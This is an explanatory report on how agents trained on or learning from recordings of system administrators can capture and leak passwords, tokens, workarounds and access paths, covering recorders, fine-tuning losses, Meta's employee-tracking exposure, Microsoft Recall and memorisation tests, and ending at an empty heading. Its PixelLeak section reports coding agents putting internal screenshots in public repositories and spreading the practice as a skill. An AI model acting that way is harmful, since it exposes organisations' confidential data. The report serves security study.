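# Security risks of agents that learn by observing privileged human operators

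## What does it mean for an agent to learn by watching an administrator?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software, either through the screen, mouse and keyboard or by typing commands in a terminal. Developers train many of these agents to imitate recordings of people at work. An agent can also learn from a recording without training, by writing down a procedure or keeping notes. An agent that learns in either way is an observing agent.

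A recording of a system administrator at work may contain passwords, access keys, shortcuts around official procedure and undocumented routes into systems. Some of this can outlast the recording and reach people who could never have logged in as the administrator.

### Why companies record people at work

Language models learned to write from text that was already on the internet. No comparable archive exists for computer work, because people publish the finished spreadsheet and not the clicks that made it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a 2024 remark by Alexandr Wang, whom Meta later hired to lead its superintelligence team, that there is "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere". Desktop data is particularly hard to collect because, as *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) points out, developers can automatically collect data from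 websites and phones but not from desktops.

So companies have turned to people who are doing the work anyway. Platformer reported that Meta was installing software to record its US employees' clicks and keystrokes. Meta decided to pause the programme in June 2026, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ repeats a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real workplace files.

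Agents can also learn computer tasks without watching an administrator. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a post by the small San Francisco company Standard Intelligence, argues that millions of hours of film editing, coding livestreams and video games are already online. The company assembled 11 million hours of screen video, though it first needed 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings to train the model that labelled it. *DeskForge* (2026) generates interactions in a controlled desktop. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) turns software manuals into practice tasks, so nobody has to demonstrate anything.

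These methods can teach an agent how an application works, but they are much less likely to teach it how a particular company's servers are connected or what its staff do when a login fails. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) argues that machine-generated demonstrations exist only for tasks the generating program can finish, so they under-represent routines that require a login. If this is right, recordings of people logged in to real systems are the hardest to replace, and I expect they also contain the most secrets.

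### What a recorder captures

A recorder runs in the background of the person's computer. The best-documented public example comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, who built a tool that people install on their own machines. Iyamu describes a recorder with a different purpose, giving an agent a memory of its user's day. Between them the two tools collect:

- video or snapshots of the screen;
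- mouse and keyboard events, with the time of each;
- the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text in a window, which exists mainly so that screen readers can work;
- application names, window titles and web addresses, and in the OpenCUA tool the HTML structure of web pages;
- clipboard events, meaning copying and pasting.

Terminal work appears both as pixels on the screen and as keystrokes. Many organisations also keep session logs, which are text records of what someone typed and what the computer displayed in response.

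Watching even one person produces more data than anyone will review by hand before an agent uses it. Over 61 calendar days on a single professional's computer, Iyamu collected 109,735 snapshots, 214,360 input events and 8.4 million rows of accessibility data.

### From recording to training example

A raw recording is too dense to train on, because a typical task produces thousands of tiny events. OpenCUA's software therefore converts each demonstration (a recorded task) into a short sequence of screen states, each paired with the action the person took in it.

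The conversion starts by compressing the actions. The software reduces mouse movements to the start and end of a click or drag, combines small scrolls into one, and merges consecutive key presses into a single string of text. It then looks for the video frame showing the screen just before each action. For clicks, it searches back to before the mouse began to move, because a frame with the pointer already on the button would reveal where to click.

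Suppose an administrator types an 18-character database password into a terminal. The recorder logs 36 events, a press and a release for each key. Compression then merges these into one action, `write("…")`, which contains the whole password. This form is easier for a model to learn from and easier to search, which helps people cleaning the data but also anyone who has stolen it.

Wang and colleagues used this process to build AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu (a version of Linux), averaging 18.6 steps each. The dataset cost about $32,000. A model trained directly on state-action pairs from 27,000 demonstrations completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The team then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write reasoning for every step at up to three levels of detail: a description of the screen, a thought about what to do,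 and a plain-language statement of the action. With this text and other improvements to the training method, a model trained on a similar number of demonstrations reached 18.5%.

AgentNet's recordings come from students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies, rather than administrators at work. Contributors signed a consent form that prohibited recording sensitive information, and they could review everything before uploading it. The team also rejected tasks that contained private material. An employer recording its own staff may take none of these precautions. Typing made up 9.8% of actions on Ubuntu, against 7.9% on Windows and 7.7% on macOS, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a terminal-oriented culture among Ubuntu users. A Linux administrator's recording therefore probably contains more typed text than an office worker's, and typed text can include passwords.

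Newer pipelines keep more data. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises OpenCUA for discarding what happens on screen between actions. Its own dataset has about 55 hours of continuous video at 30 frames per second, covering some 10,000 tasks, with every click and keystroke timed to the millisecond. Annotators also labelled every visible element in selected frames, and text-recognition software transcribed longer passages such as source code. Labelling and transcription can turn a secret that appears in a screenshot into searchable text.

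Other developers do without a keyboard log. They train an inverse dynamics model to infer what the user did between one screen and the next. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks and typing from unlabelled video after training on recordings made with OpenCUA's tool, and *Watch and Learn* (2025) predicts the action from two consecutive screens. Standard Intelligence gives the example that if a "K" appears, the user almost certainly pressed K. The company also infers that someone copied text if it later appears elsewhere. Deleting the keystroke log therefore does not delete what the person typed if the screen displayed it. A password field that shows only dots is safer, since the pixels reveal at most the password's length.

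Recordings can also be reused to train other models, and once a dataset is public, its creators have little control over which models learn from it. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides software that converts stored demonstrations into the training formats of 14 model families. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) includes 22,625 AgentNet tasks in a new dataset for training models that judge whether an agent succeeded.

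### Input, target and the whole log

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on worked examples. Each example has an input and a target, which is the output the model is trained to produce. In OpenCUA, the input contains the task instruction, a few recent screenshots and short descriptions of earlier steps, and the target is the reasoning and action for the next step.

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the target, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this quantity:

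loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each term is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. The input *x* affects what the model learns, but the formula has no term for its tokens, so training doesn't directly reward the model for reproducing them.

The target therefore contains the administrator's typed password, and training rewards the model for reproducing it character for character. The target may contain the password twice, because under OpenCUA's instructions the plain-language description of a typing action should also include the expected text. That description then becomes part of the input for later steps.

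An access key that only appears on the screen starts out as pixels in the input. But OpenCUA trains on a mixture of its three levels of reasoning, and the most detailed level includes a written description of the screen, including its text. If the model writing that description copies the key, the key ends up in the target even though the administrator never typed it.

Training on a whole session log removes the distinction. Here the developer treats the log as one long text, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, and trains the model to predict all of it:

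loss = −[log p(*z*₁) + log p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) + … + log p(*z*ₘ | *z*₁ … *z*ₘ₋₁)]

A model trained to predict every token in a recorded session learns from the computer's output as well as the administrator's commands. If the administrator displays a configuration file that contains a database password, the model gets the same training signal to produce the password as to produce the command that displayed it. A developer can avoid this by excluding the computer's output from the loss, but has to choose to do so. Researchers can test how much this choice matters in practice by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data.

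### Where an observation can persist

A password learned in training is stored in the model's weights, but not as text that an investigator could search for. Extracting it requires either a copy of the weights or the ability to query the model, which any customer of a commercial product may have. Deleting the recording after training does not remove the password from the model. The reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the recording and retrain without it, but this does not fix copies that other people have already downloaded.

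A saved skill is a reusable procedure that an agent writes from a demonstration, as text or code. Anyone who can open the file can read it, and so can any agent that loads it, so skills are easier to inspect than weights and easier to steal from. Deleting a skill means deleting the file, its backups, its earlier versions and any copies colleagues have installed.

Agent memory consists of notes that software stores and later places in the agent's input. Iyamu's system, for example, uses fixed rules, with no language model, to turn recorded activity into notes. An agent reading the notes correctly answered 98.4% of questions about the user's day, although the only test data came from the author's own computer. By default, the notes record how many keys the user pressed but not which ones. They also include applications and references to the pages the user visited. A separate function returns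 the click-by-click steps behind an activity so that software can replay it.

Any agent connected to Iyamu's server can request these notes, and a person may be able to get them by asking one. Deletion is comparatively simple because each note points to the raw records it came from, so the operator can remove those records and rebuild the notes. Notes that a language model wrote freely may lack these pointers.

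One recording can feed all of these stores, and clearing one does not clear the others. If the recording exposes a password, changing the password makes every copy useless. That does not help if the recording exposes a workaround (a way of getting a task done that departs from official procedure) or a forgotten server that still accepts connections.

### Why the administrator is a special case

A privileged operator is a person whose account has permissions that ordinary accounts lack. For example, a system administrator's password may give access to every user's files. Engineers on call for a cloud service are often privileged operators too.

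Many of the secrets administrators use are also shared. A team may use one main password for an old server, and a backup program may use a key that several engineers can read. If such a secret leaks, the server's records show only the shared account, not who used it. Replacing the secret means finding every person and program that depends on it, which is one reason shared passwords tend to stay in use for years.

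An agent that watches an administrator may not see why an action was permitted. Suppose the administrator resets a colleague's login after checking their identity by phone, or turns off a firewall rule for ten minutes during an outage. The action was acceptable because of the administrator's role and what others had agreed to. OpenCUA's format stores a task as an instruction followed by alternating states and actions. Some of the missing context may be visible on screen, and a capable model may infer more, but the format has no field for the account's permissions or the phone call.

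Organisations usually contain such risks with least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. An agent that has watched an administrator delete a server still cannot delete one from an ordinary account, because the system checks the account's permissions. But least privilege offers less protection if the agent has seen a password or key, which grants access to whoever presents it. An agent that remembers an administrator's password can do what the administrator can wherever that password is enough to log in, even if its own account has narrow access.

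## What do recordings of administrators contain?

Suppose a company's payroll job has failed overnight, and an administrator has to restart it. She records the repair so that an agent can learn to do it, and explains what she is doing as she works.

She opens the job scheduler in her browser, which requires the password of a service account (an account used by a program, not a person). She copies the password from her password manager and pastes it into a field that shows only dots. Next she opens a terminal and tests the database login with a command that includes a database token, visible on screen. The test times out because her laptop cannot reach the database directly. So she connects through `jump02`, an old server that her team has used for years but that isn't listed in any inventory, and clears a lock that the failed run left behind. The scheduler still won't start the job until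 a second person approves it. Her colleague is asleep, so she switches off the approval check, starts the job, and switches the check back on.

Everyone is paid on time, and the recording of the administrator's work now contains a password, a token, a workaround and an undocumented access path, which is a working but officially unrecorded route into a system.

### Which channel captures what

Each of the recorder's data streams captures a different part of what she did.

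| Channel | Pasted password | Typed token | Old server | Approval check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | No, only dots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keystrokes | No, only the paste shortcut | Yes | Yes | No, she uses the mouse |
| Clipboard | Yes, if the recorder saves the contents | No | No | No |
| Terminal output | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Window titles | No | Unlikely | Often, if the title shows the server's name | Only the name of the settings page |
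| Spoken narration | Unlikely | Unlikely | If she mentions it | If she mentions it, perhaps with her reason |

When an administrator pastes a password, the recording can expose it even if the video does not show it. The clipboard data contains the password unless the recorder logs only that she pasted something. If she types the password instead, the keystroke data contains it.

Sudo (2022), the project behind a program that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator, demonstrates the same gap in a terminal recording of someone changing a user's password. On replay, nothing appears after the prompt "New password:". But a separate file of typed input contains `passwd bla^Mblabla^Mblabla^M^D`, which includes the new password, "blabla", twice (`^M` is the Enter key).

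Sudo has an option to hide such passwords. It watches the terminal's output for a password prompt, then logs stars in place of what the user types until the user presses Enter or a character appears on the screen. The masking stops early if a program prints anything while the user is typing, so a program that displays a star for each character can leave the real password in the log.

The database token has the opposite problem of appearing almost everywhere in the recording. Terminals normally echo (display) what someone types, so the token is in the terminal's output as well as the keystrokes.

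Terminal output can also contain secrets that nobody typed during the session. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports finding an access key in a list of running programs during an audit of agents' session logs. Someone had started one of the programs with a command that included the key as a fallback in case there was no stored key, and the list showed the whole command. The payroll administrator could expose her token again in the same way if she listed running programs while her login test was still waiting to time out.

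Careless software makes recordings more likely to contain credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills that people install for agents and catalogued 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were exposures through console logs, debugging output and similar responses. Because this percentage is a share of the problems found, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary command prints a secret.

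Support work creates similar screens. *PerceptFence* (2026) tests an assistant that watches a developer's or support engineer's shared screen, using eight typical displays, including a settings file open in an editor, a log from an automated software build, a customer's record in a support console, and a private key printed in a terminal. Another display shows base64-encoded secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Base64 text looks scrambled, but anyone can decode it without a key.

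Narration is the part of a recording most likely to explain a workaround. If the administrator says "I'm turning approval off because nobody is awake", the recording contains her reason as well as her click. Not every dataset includes narration. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) puts screen video, audio, keystrokes and window information on a single timeline, but the public release omits the microphone recordings to protect participants.

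### What session recorders keep by default

Whether the session logs that organisations keep for auditing contain hidden passwords depends largely on one setting, and products differ on it.

According to Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL*, the session recorder for the company's widely used version of Linux does not save typed input by default, and turning on input recording captures every password in plaintext. A later manual, *Configuring session recording by using the CLI*, gives the same default. By contrast, One Identity's *Safeguard for Sudo 7.1.1* describes a commercial product that logs keystrokes at password prompts unless the customer disables this.

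Documentation sometimes conflicts even about the same software. Red Hat's recorder is a program called tlog. SIMP's *Session Audit*, part of the manual for a toolkit that secures Linux machines, states that tlog skips input whenever the terminal has stopped echoing, as it does at most password prompts. That is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's warning about every password. The versions or settings may differ, so an organisation would be wise to type a dummy password and look for it in the log. SIMP also warns that the logs will record sensitive details even though tlog skips this input.

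None of these settings protects the payroll token, because the terminal echoed it and even a recorder that saves only output captures the echo. AWS, whose session logs contain commands and their output, recommends that users turn echo off before entering a password. This works only if the administrator remembers to do it during an outage.

A developer collecting demonstrations has a reason to record typed input, even though that setting is riskier. The agent learns from the person's actions, and typed input is the cleanest record of them. An auditor can often manage with the output alone.

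### Secrets, workarounds and access paths

The four items in the payroll recording are of three different kinds, and a company needs a different response to each.

Secrets are strings that grant access. Software can search for many of them because they have a recognisable form. For example, a GitHub access token may begin with `ghp_`. The database token could well have a similar prefix. The service-account password probably does not, since a password can be almost any string, but the company can search for the exact value if it knows it. The company can also change both secrets.

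Workarounds are sequences of ordinary actions. The administrator switched off the approval check with one click on a control meant for that purpose, and a colleague doing authorised maintenance would click in the same place. Her click was a workaround because nobody had agreed to it and a real payroll run was about to start, but the click itself doesn't show either fact. A rule that searched for the words "approval" and "off" would also flag the maintenance, and it would miss someone who avoided the check another way, such as by labelling the run as a test.

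Changing a password doesn't fix this, because anyone whose account can edit the setting can repeat the click. The company would have to change the scheduler so that no one can switch off the check alone.

Recordings can reveal access paths through the network, for example that `jump02` accepts connections from staff laptops and can reach the payroll database. Software can find server names in a recording, but the name `jump02` doesn't indicate that the server is important. Checking every name against the inventory would flag it, but would also flag every temporary machine, nickname and typing mistake. Deleting all server names would be more thorough, but would prevent the agent from learning where to connect.

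If the company changes the database token, `jump02` still works for anyone with another valid login. To close the route, the company must first find out what else depends on the server, then restrict it or shut it down.

The best evidence that routes are valuable in their own right comes from dotfiles, the files in which Linux users keep their personal settings. Many people publish theirs on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Connecting the .dotfiles*, by Jungwirth, Saha and colleagues, points out that a stolen private key may be of limited use if the system it opens is behind several intermediate servers. But a settings file for SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, can list the exact chain of servers to go through. The paper also describes a December 2021 case in which an ethical hacker fully compromised the Dutch tax authority through an employee's published dotfiles.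 One of these files, a list of known servers, helped show where the leaked credentials would work.

The payroll recording gives a thief the same combination of a token and directions for using it. Sometimes one string contains both, because a database address can include a username and password before the server's name. Masking the password in such an address still leaves the username and the server's name visible.

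### How often do secrets turn up?

The most useful count comes from the session logs of professional and hobbyist security testers. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 logs that an open-source security agent sent to its developers over 14 months. A scan found that users had pasted credentials into their prompts in 1,059 sessions (0.46%). It also found internal server names, storage locations or customers' subdomains in 1,758 sessions (0.76%).

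If every session independently had a 0.46% chance of containing a credential, a collection of about 150 sessions would be as likely as not to contain at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0046)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5

The leaks were unevenly distributed. GitHub tokens appeared in 17 sessions but under only four usernames. One token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions of a single user, who was logged in as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. An average is therefore a poor guide to any one administrator's recordings, which may contain no secrets or hundreds of copies of one.

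The 0.46% figure probably underestimates how common secrets are in these logs. The scan looked for nine families of credential with recognisable formats, so it would have missed the payroll job's service-account password. It also covered only the text of prompts, but secrets appear in the output of commands too. About 68,000 of the sessions ran under root or unidentified usernames, typically on lab machines or in automated tests, where there may have been nobody to paste in a secret.

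The 0.76%, by contrast, probably overstates how often real access paths appear. Many of the matches were machines in practice labs or standard names such as `host.docker.internal`, which many computers share. The scan found live credentials in fewer than one session in 200, so Mayoral-Vilches's claim that users "routinely" paste them is strongly worded. The paper also argues that security work needs specialised, privately hosted models, and Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, offers security models of its own.

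Jungwirth and colleagues found a much higher rate in dotfiles. They searched 124,230 public collections, including old versions, and found possible API keys in 11,758 of them (9.5%). They also found 9,452 private keys in 1,489 collections (1.2%). The API-key figure should be discounted somewhat because it includes tens of thousands of client IDs, which identify an application but do not normally grant access alone, and because the researchers, for ethical reasons, did not test whether any key still worked. A collection of files built up over years also offers more chances for a mistake than one session does.

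Shell histories are closer to what an administrator types. A shell, the program that reads commands in a terminal, saves those commands to a file. According to *Unsecured Credentials* in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, these files typically keep a user's last 1,000 commands, and attackers search them for credentials. The payroll token would normally end up in such a file. So would a password that someone typed at the command prompt, thinking the computer had already asked for it. The security company Sophos describes this mistake as a common way for passwords to get there.

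It is less clear how often this happens. The blog corte.si describes an informal search of shell histories that people had published on GitHub, which turned up only a handful of really damaging cases. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that not every history file is full of passwords.

Public terminal recordings do not provide a better figure for how often sessions contain secrets. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a site where developers share their terminal sessions, and kept 9,492. It discarded recordings that exposed credentials or personal information, but also those that were too short, used unsuitable software or could not be reproduced, so the drop does not measure how many contained secrets. *Neural Computers* (2026) also draws on asciinema and removed sessions containing sensitive strings. Chu and colleagues note that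 most of the recordings they used were planned showcases. Someone who rehearses a session and chooses to publish it is less likely to leave a password in it than an administrator making an urgent repair.

*PerceptFence* uses only synthetic screens and secrets, so it can't establish how often secrets appear in real recordings of support work. The manuals for privileged-session recorders show that passwords can enter the logs, but they don't report how often this happens.

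There appears to be no published count of secrets in administrators' demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' OpenCUA dataset comes closest to the data needed, but they rejected tasks containing private information, so it cannot show how common such information was in the raw recordings. The security company Malwarebytes' *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review* (2026) asserts that keystroke and screen data "often contains secrets". This is plausible, since Meta's programme covered email, chat and a code editor, but the article gives no figure.

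The rate for administrators could be higher than for the security testers, because administrators handle secrets all day. It could be lower if they use password managers and know someone is recording them.

Counting secrets in screen recordings is also difficult. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight AI models could find private information in screenshots of agents at work. On average, the models found 52.9% of the private items on Android phones but only 13.5% on PCs, where screens are more crowded. The test was demanding because a model had to give both the text and its position. A company could more easily search its recordings, including text extracted from the video, for the exact passwords and tokens it already holds. That search would find the service-account password and the database token, but not `jump02` or the approval check.

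## Who can reach the recordings before a model is trained?

A company that searches its recordings for passwords has to give some person or program access to every recording. Anyone else who obtains that access can run the same search, so the recordings are worth stealing even if the company never trains a model on them.

Many people may have legitimate access to the recordings. Engineers maintain the database, researchers prepare the training data, and annotators may label it. An AI agent running under one of their accounts can usually open whatever that person can. An intruder needs to take over only one of these accounts to reach the recordings. A mistake in the permissions can also open them to people who should have no access, as happened at Meta.

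### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta told its US employees about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in April 2026. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that MCI's software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Gadget Review's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program After Internal Data Leak* lists Google, LinkedIn, Slack, GitHub and Atlassian's tools among the services MCI covered. An administrator could spend much of the day in these services, because Slack carries workplace chat and many engineering teams track faults and repairs in Atlassian's products.

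The software could also record Gmail. When employees raised this, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested they avoid checking personal email on a work computer. He also said nobody could opt out on a company laptop, Platformer reported.

Bosworth called the programme "tightly controlled" and said it used the same storage systems and access controls as other sensitive datasets, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Common Dreams reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had assured staff that nobody was watching how they used their computers. His assurance described how Meta meant to use the recordings, not who could open them.

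Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and more than 1,800 of them eventually signed a petition against it. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* called it "inevitable" that Meta would collect sensitive data and warned of breaches. It also cited the €91 million fine that the Irish data protection regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text.

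Facebook's password logging is a useful precedent because it exposed passwords without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that employees of the company, now Meta, had built applications that logged users' passwords unencrypted on internal servers. A senior employee said that the investigation had so far indicated between 200 million and 600 million affected users, and that more than 20,000 employees could search the logs.

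Technical evidence also supported the fear about MCI. In May 2026, Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling described an analysis of MCI's log files that one employee had made with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude and others had replicated. According to the analysis, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to employees' code changes, the web addresses they visited and anything they copied and pasted. MCI then stored this data unencrypted. If the payroll administrator had worked at Meta, her pasted password could well have ended up in these files, even though her screen showed only dots.

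The recordings could also include people outside the programme. Meta did not run MCI on its European employees' computers, but *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that MCI captured the emails and chats they exchanged with US colleagues. If an engineer in Dublin sent a password to an administrator in California, MCI could have recorded it.

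*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that in early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. By then the programme had been running for about six weeks. Pausing the recording, like turning off a terminal's echo, works only if the person remembers to do it in time.

On Monday 22 June, staff were told in a security notice that anyone in the company could open data MCI had collected. WIRED reported that the exposure covered 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and querying very large datasets. The tables included prompts employees had written to AI systems, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reported that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe)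 to 5.

Meta suspended the programme the same day. Apostol reports in *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* that the software was still recording that afternoon because the pause took time to reach every computer.

Bosworth blamed "misconfigured ACLs", or access control lists, which state which accounts may open a file or table. He also acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. So Meta may well have written sensible rules but left the data open by misapplying them.

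An error like this also undermines least privilege, because an ordinary employee who finds an administrator's token in a table of recordings can use it.

### Did anyone read the data, or train on it?

Meta said it had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by its employees. That statement is only weak evidence that no employee looked at the data, because Meta made it on the day the problem came to light, while Bosworth was still telling staff that the company needed to "track down every data access". An employee quoted by Rollet and Dixit also saw no sign of malicious access, but was angry that Meta had not locked the data down as promised. Meta does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

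WIRED wrote that the exposed data was believed to include keystrokes and screen content, and the earlier analysis had found clipboard contents in MCI's logs. With that much material from that many people, the data probably included some passwords, although no report lists any and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

Reports conflict on whether Meta trained a model on the recordings. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) states that MCI "feeds the lot into Meta's models as training data", but this is part of a general description of the programme and doesn't identify a model, so it may only restate the programme's purpose. Business Standard is more cautious and the better guide here. It reported in September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

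In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta said it had not permanently cancelled the programme, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft had run into a related problem two years earlier with Recall, a Windows feature that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for something they saw before. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to store the snapshots and the text that software extracted from them on the user's computer.

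Security researchers who tried an early version of Recall found that it stored the text it captured from the screen in an unencrypted database. Windows disk encryption protected the database while the laptop was switched off, but the database was readable whenever the user was logged in. One of the researchers, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool called TotalRecall that copied and searched the database. Malicious software running under the user's account could do the same. Such software normally has to wait for the user to type a password, but Recall might have captured one weeks earlier.

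Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the feature. In the version generally released in April 2025, Recall is off until the user turns it on. Microsoft encrypted the snapshots and the database, and users must prove who they are with a face, fingerprint or PIN before searching them. Windows decrypts them in an enclave, a part of memory isolated from other programs, including those with administrator rights. Microsoft also added a filter that is supposed to skip screens showing passwords or card numbers.

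Avram Piltch tested a preview for the website Tom's Hardware in December 2024 and found that the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops but missed a card number typed into Notepad and a Social Security number in a loan application. In 2026 Hagenah released a new version of TotalRecall that waits for the user to unlock Recall and then takes the data from the less protected program that displays it. Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability.

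The redesign was still a large improvement, since malicious software can no longer get the data just by copying a file. But much of the redesign would be hard to apply to training data. Recall's snapshots have one intended reader, so Microsoft can tie access to that person's face or fingerprint. Researchers and training software must be able to read training data, so access can't be limited to the person recorded.

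Recall also keeps each person's history on a separate computer, so an attacker who wants the histories of 1,000 administrators has to break into 1,000 computers. Meta put its employees' recordings in shared tables, where one permissions error exposed many people at once.

### PixelLeak

Recordings can also leak without anyone breaking into a company's storage. In September 2026 the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, a report on more than 13,000 internal images that AI agents used by developers at over 300 organisations had exposed on GitHub.

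Each case Glow investigated began with a developer's routine request that an agent change how a piece of software looked and show colleagues the screen before and after. GitHub lets people attach images to a private code review through its website, but coding agents work from the command line, where this feature isn't available. The agents instead put the images in a public repository (a project folder on GitHub that anyone can open) and linked to them from the private review.

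Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The task was to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game. The agent created a new public repository for the two screenshots. In the reasoning Glow quotes, it worked out that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository, but did not consider who else would see them in a public one.

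Some of the real images were much more sensitive than a Minesweeper header. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed an internal treasury and settlement console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. They also included two screen recordings that walked through the console used to move money. These recordings could help a thief even if they contain no password, because they show which screens to go through and in what order.

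The practice also spread between agents. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software vendor had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

Companies had trouble noticing this. In 93% of cases, Glow found images in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. Tools that scan for leaked secrets generally read text, not images, so they could miss a password in a screenshot even when they scanned the right repository.

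*PixelLeak* is good evidence that agents will publish internal screens while trying to complete an ordinary task. It is weaker evidence that those screens expose passwords. Glow's summary mentions exposed secrets and live administrator access, but its report does not count how many of the 13,000 images showed either, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. The images also came from agents working on software, not from recordings made to train them. But an agent that prepares administrators' recordings for review could make the same mistake with more sensitive material.

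### What an intruder gains

Like published dotfiles, recordings can give a thief both a secret and the information needed to use it, because a server's name and the key that grants access to it can easily appear together. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) describes screens full of customer identifiers, internal server names and API keys. Beaumont's claim that this is true of "every frame" is surely exaggerated, and his company sells screen-recording software.

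A shared store makes this worse because an intruder can combine recordings. They might find a password in one administrator's session and learn from a colleague's where it works and how to get there. A search for `jump02`, the unlisted server in the payroll example, would show everyone who had used it, their accounts and the systems they reached from it.

The number of secrets also grows with the number of people. Mayoral-Vilches found credentials in 0.46% of security testers' sessions. If a company recorded one session a day from each of 1,000 people for 40 working days, the same rate would give:

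1,000 × 40 × 0.0046 = 184 sessions containing a credential

This is only an illustration, since the rate comes from a different kind of work and a few users accounted for most of the leaks. But an intruder may need only one of the 184 credentials, if it belongs to an administrator.

Several things limit what a thief could do with stolen recordings. Many passwords and tokens will have expired or changed by the time of the theft. Many systems also require a second proof of identity, such as a phone code that expires minutes after it appears on screen. The volume of data is another obstacle, since the AI models tested in *GUIGuard-Bench* missed most of the private items in PC screenshots. Volume offers less protection when the store also contains keystrokes and clipboard contents, because a thief can quickly search them as text.

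An exposure creates a lot of work for the company even if nobody exploits it. Unless its access records can show that no one opened the data, the company has to assume that someone may have copied every secret in the recordings. It then has to find and change those secrets.

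## When does a model memorise a secret typed in a demonstration?

Even if nobody steals the recordings, training can copy some of their secrets into a model's weights. A model has memorised a specific item of its training data if it can reproduce that item when it is not in the model's input. An agent that types a code it can read on the screen has therefore shown only that it can copy the code, not that it has memorised it.

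### Canaries and exposure

Researchers test for memorisation by planting canaries (made-up secrets) in the training data and checking afterwards whether the model has memorised them. Real passwords are harder to test with because researchers may not know which ones are in the data or how often they occur. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced canaries for this purpose, along with a score called exposure.

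The obvious test is to prompt the model and see whether it produces the canary. But a model may have partly memorised a secret without being ready to produce it. Exposure detects this. The researcher takes a list of candidates in the same format as the canary, calculates how probable the model finds each one, and notes where the true canary ranks:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

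With 20,000 candidates, the scores work out as follows:

- rank 1: 14.29 − 0 = 14.29, the maximum
- rank 20: 14.29 − 4.32 = 9.97
- rank 7,600: 14.29 − 12.89 = 1.40

Each extra point of exposure means the rank has halved. A model that has never seen the canary ranks it roughly at random, typically around 10,000th, which gives an exposure of 1. The maximum exposure depends on the length of the list, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

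A model can assign a secret a higher probability than any alternative and still fail to produce it when asked. It writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token can lead away from the most likely complete answer. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small language model. The planted number then ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Simply asking for the number would have produced a wrong one, although a more careful search could still find it.

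### The screen-reading experiment

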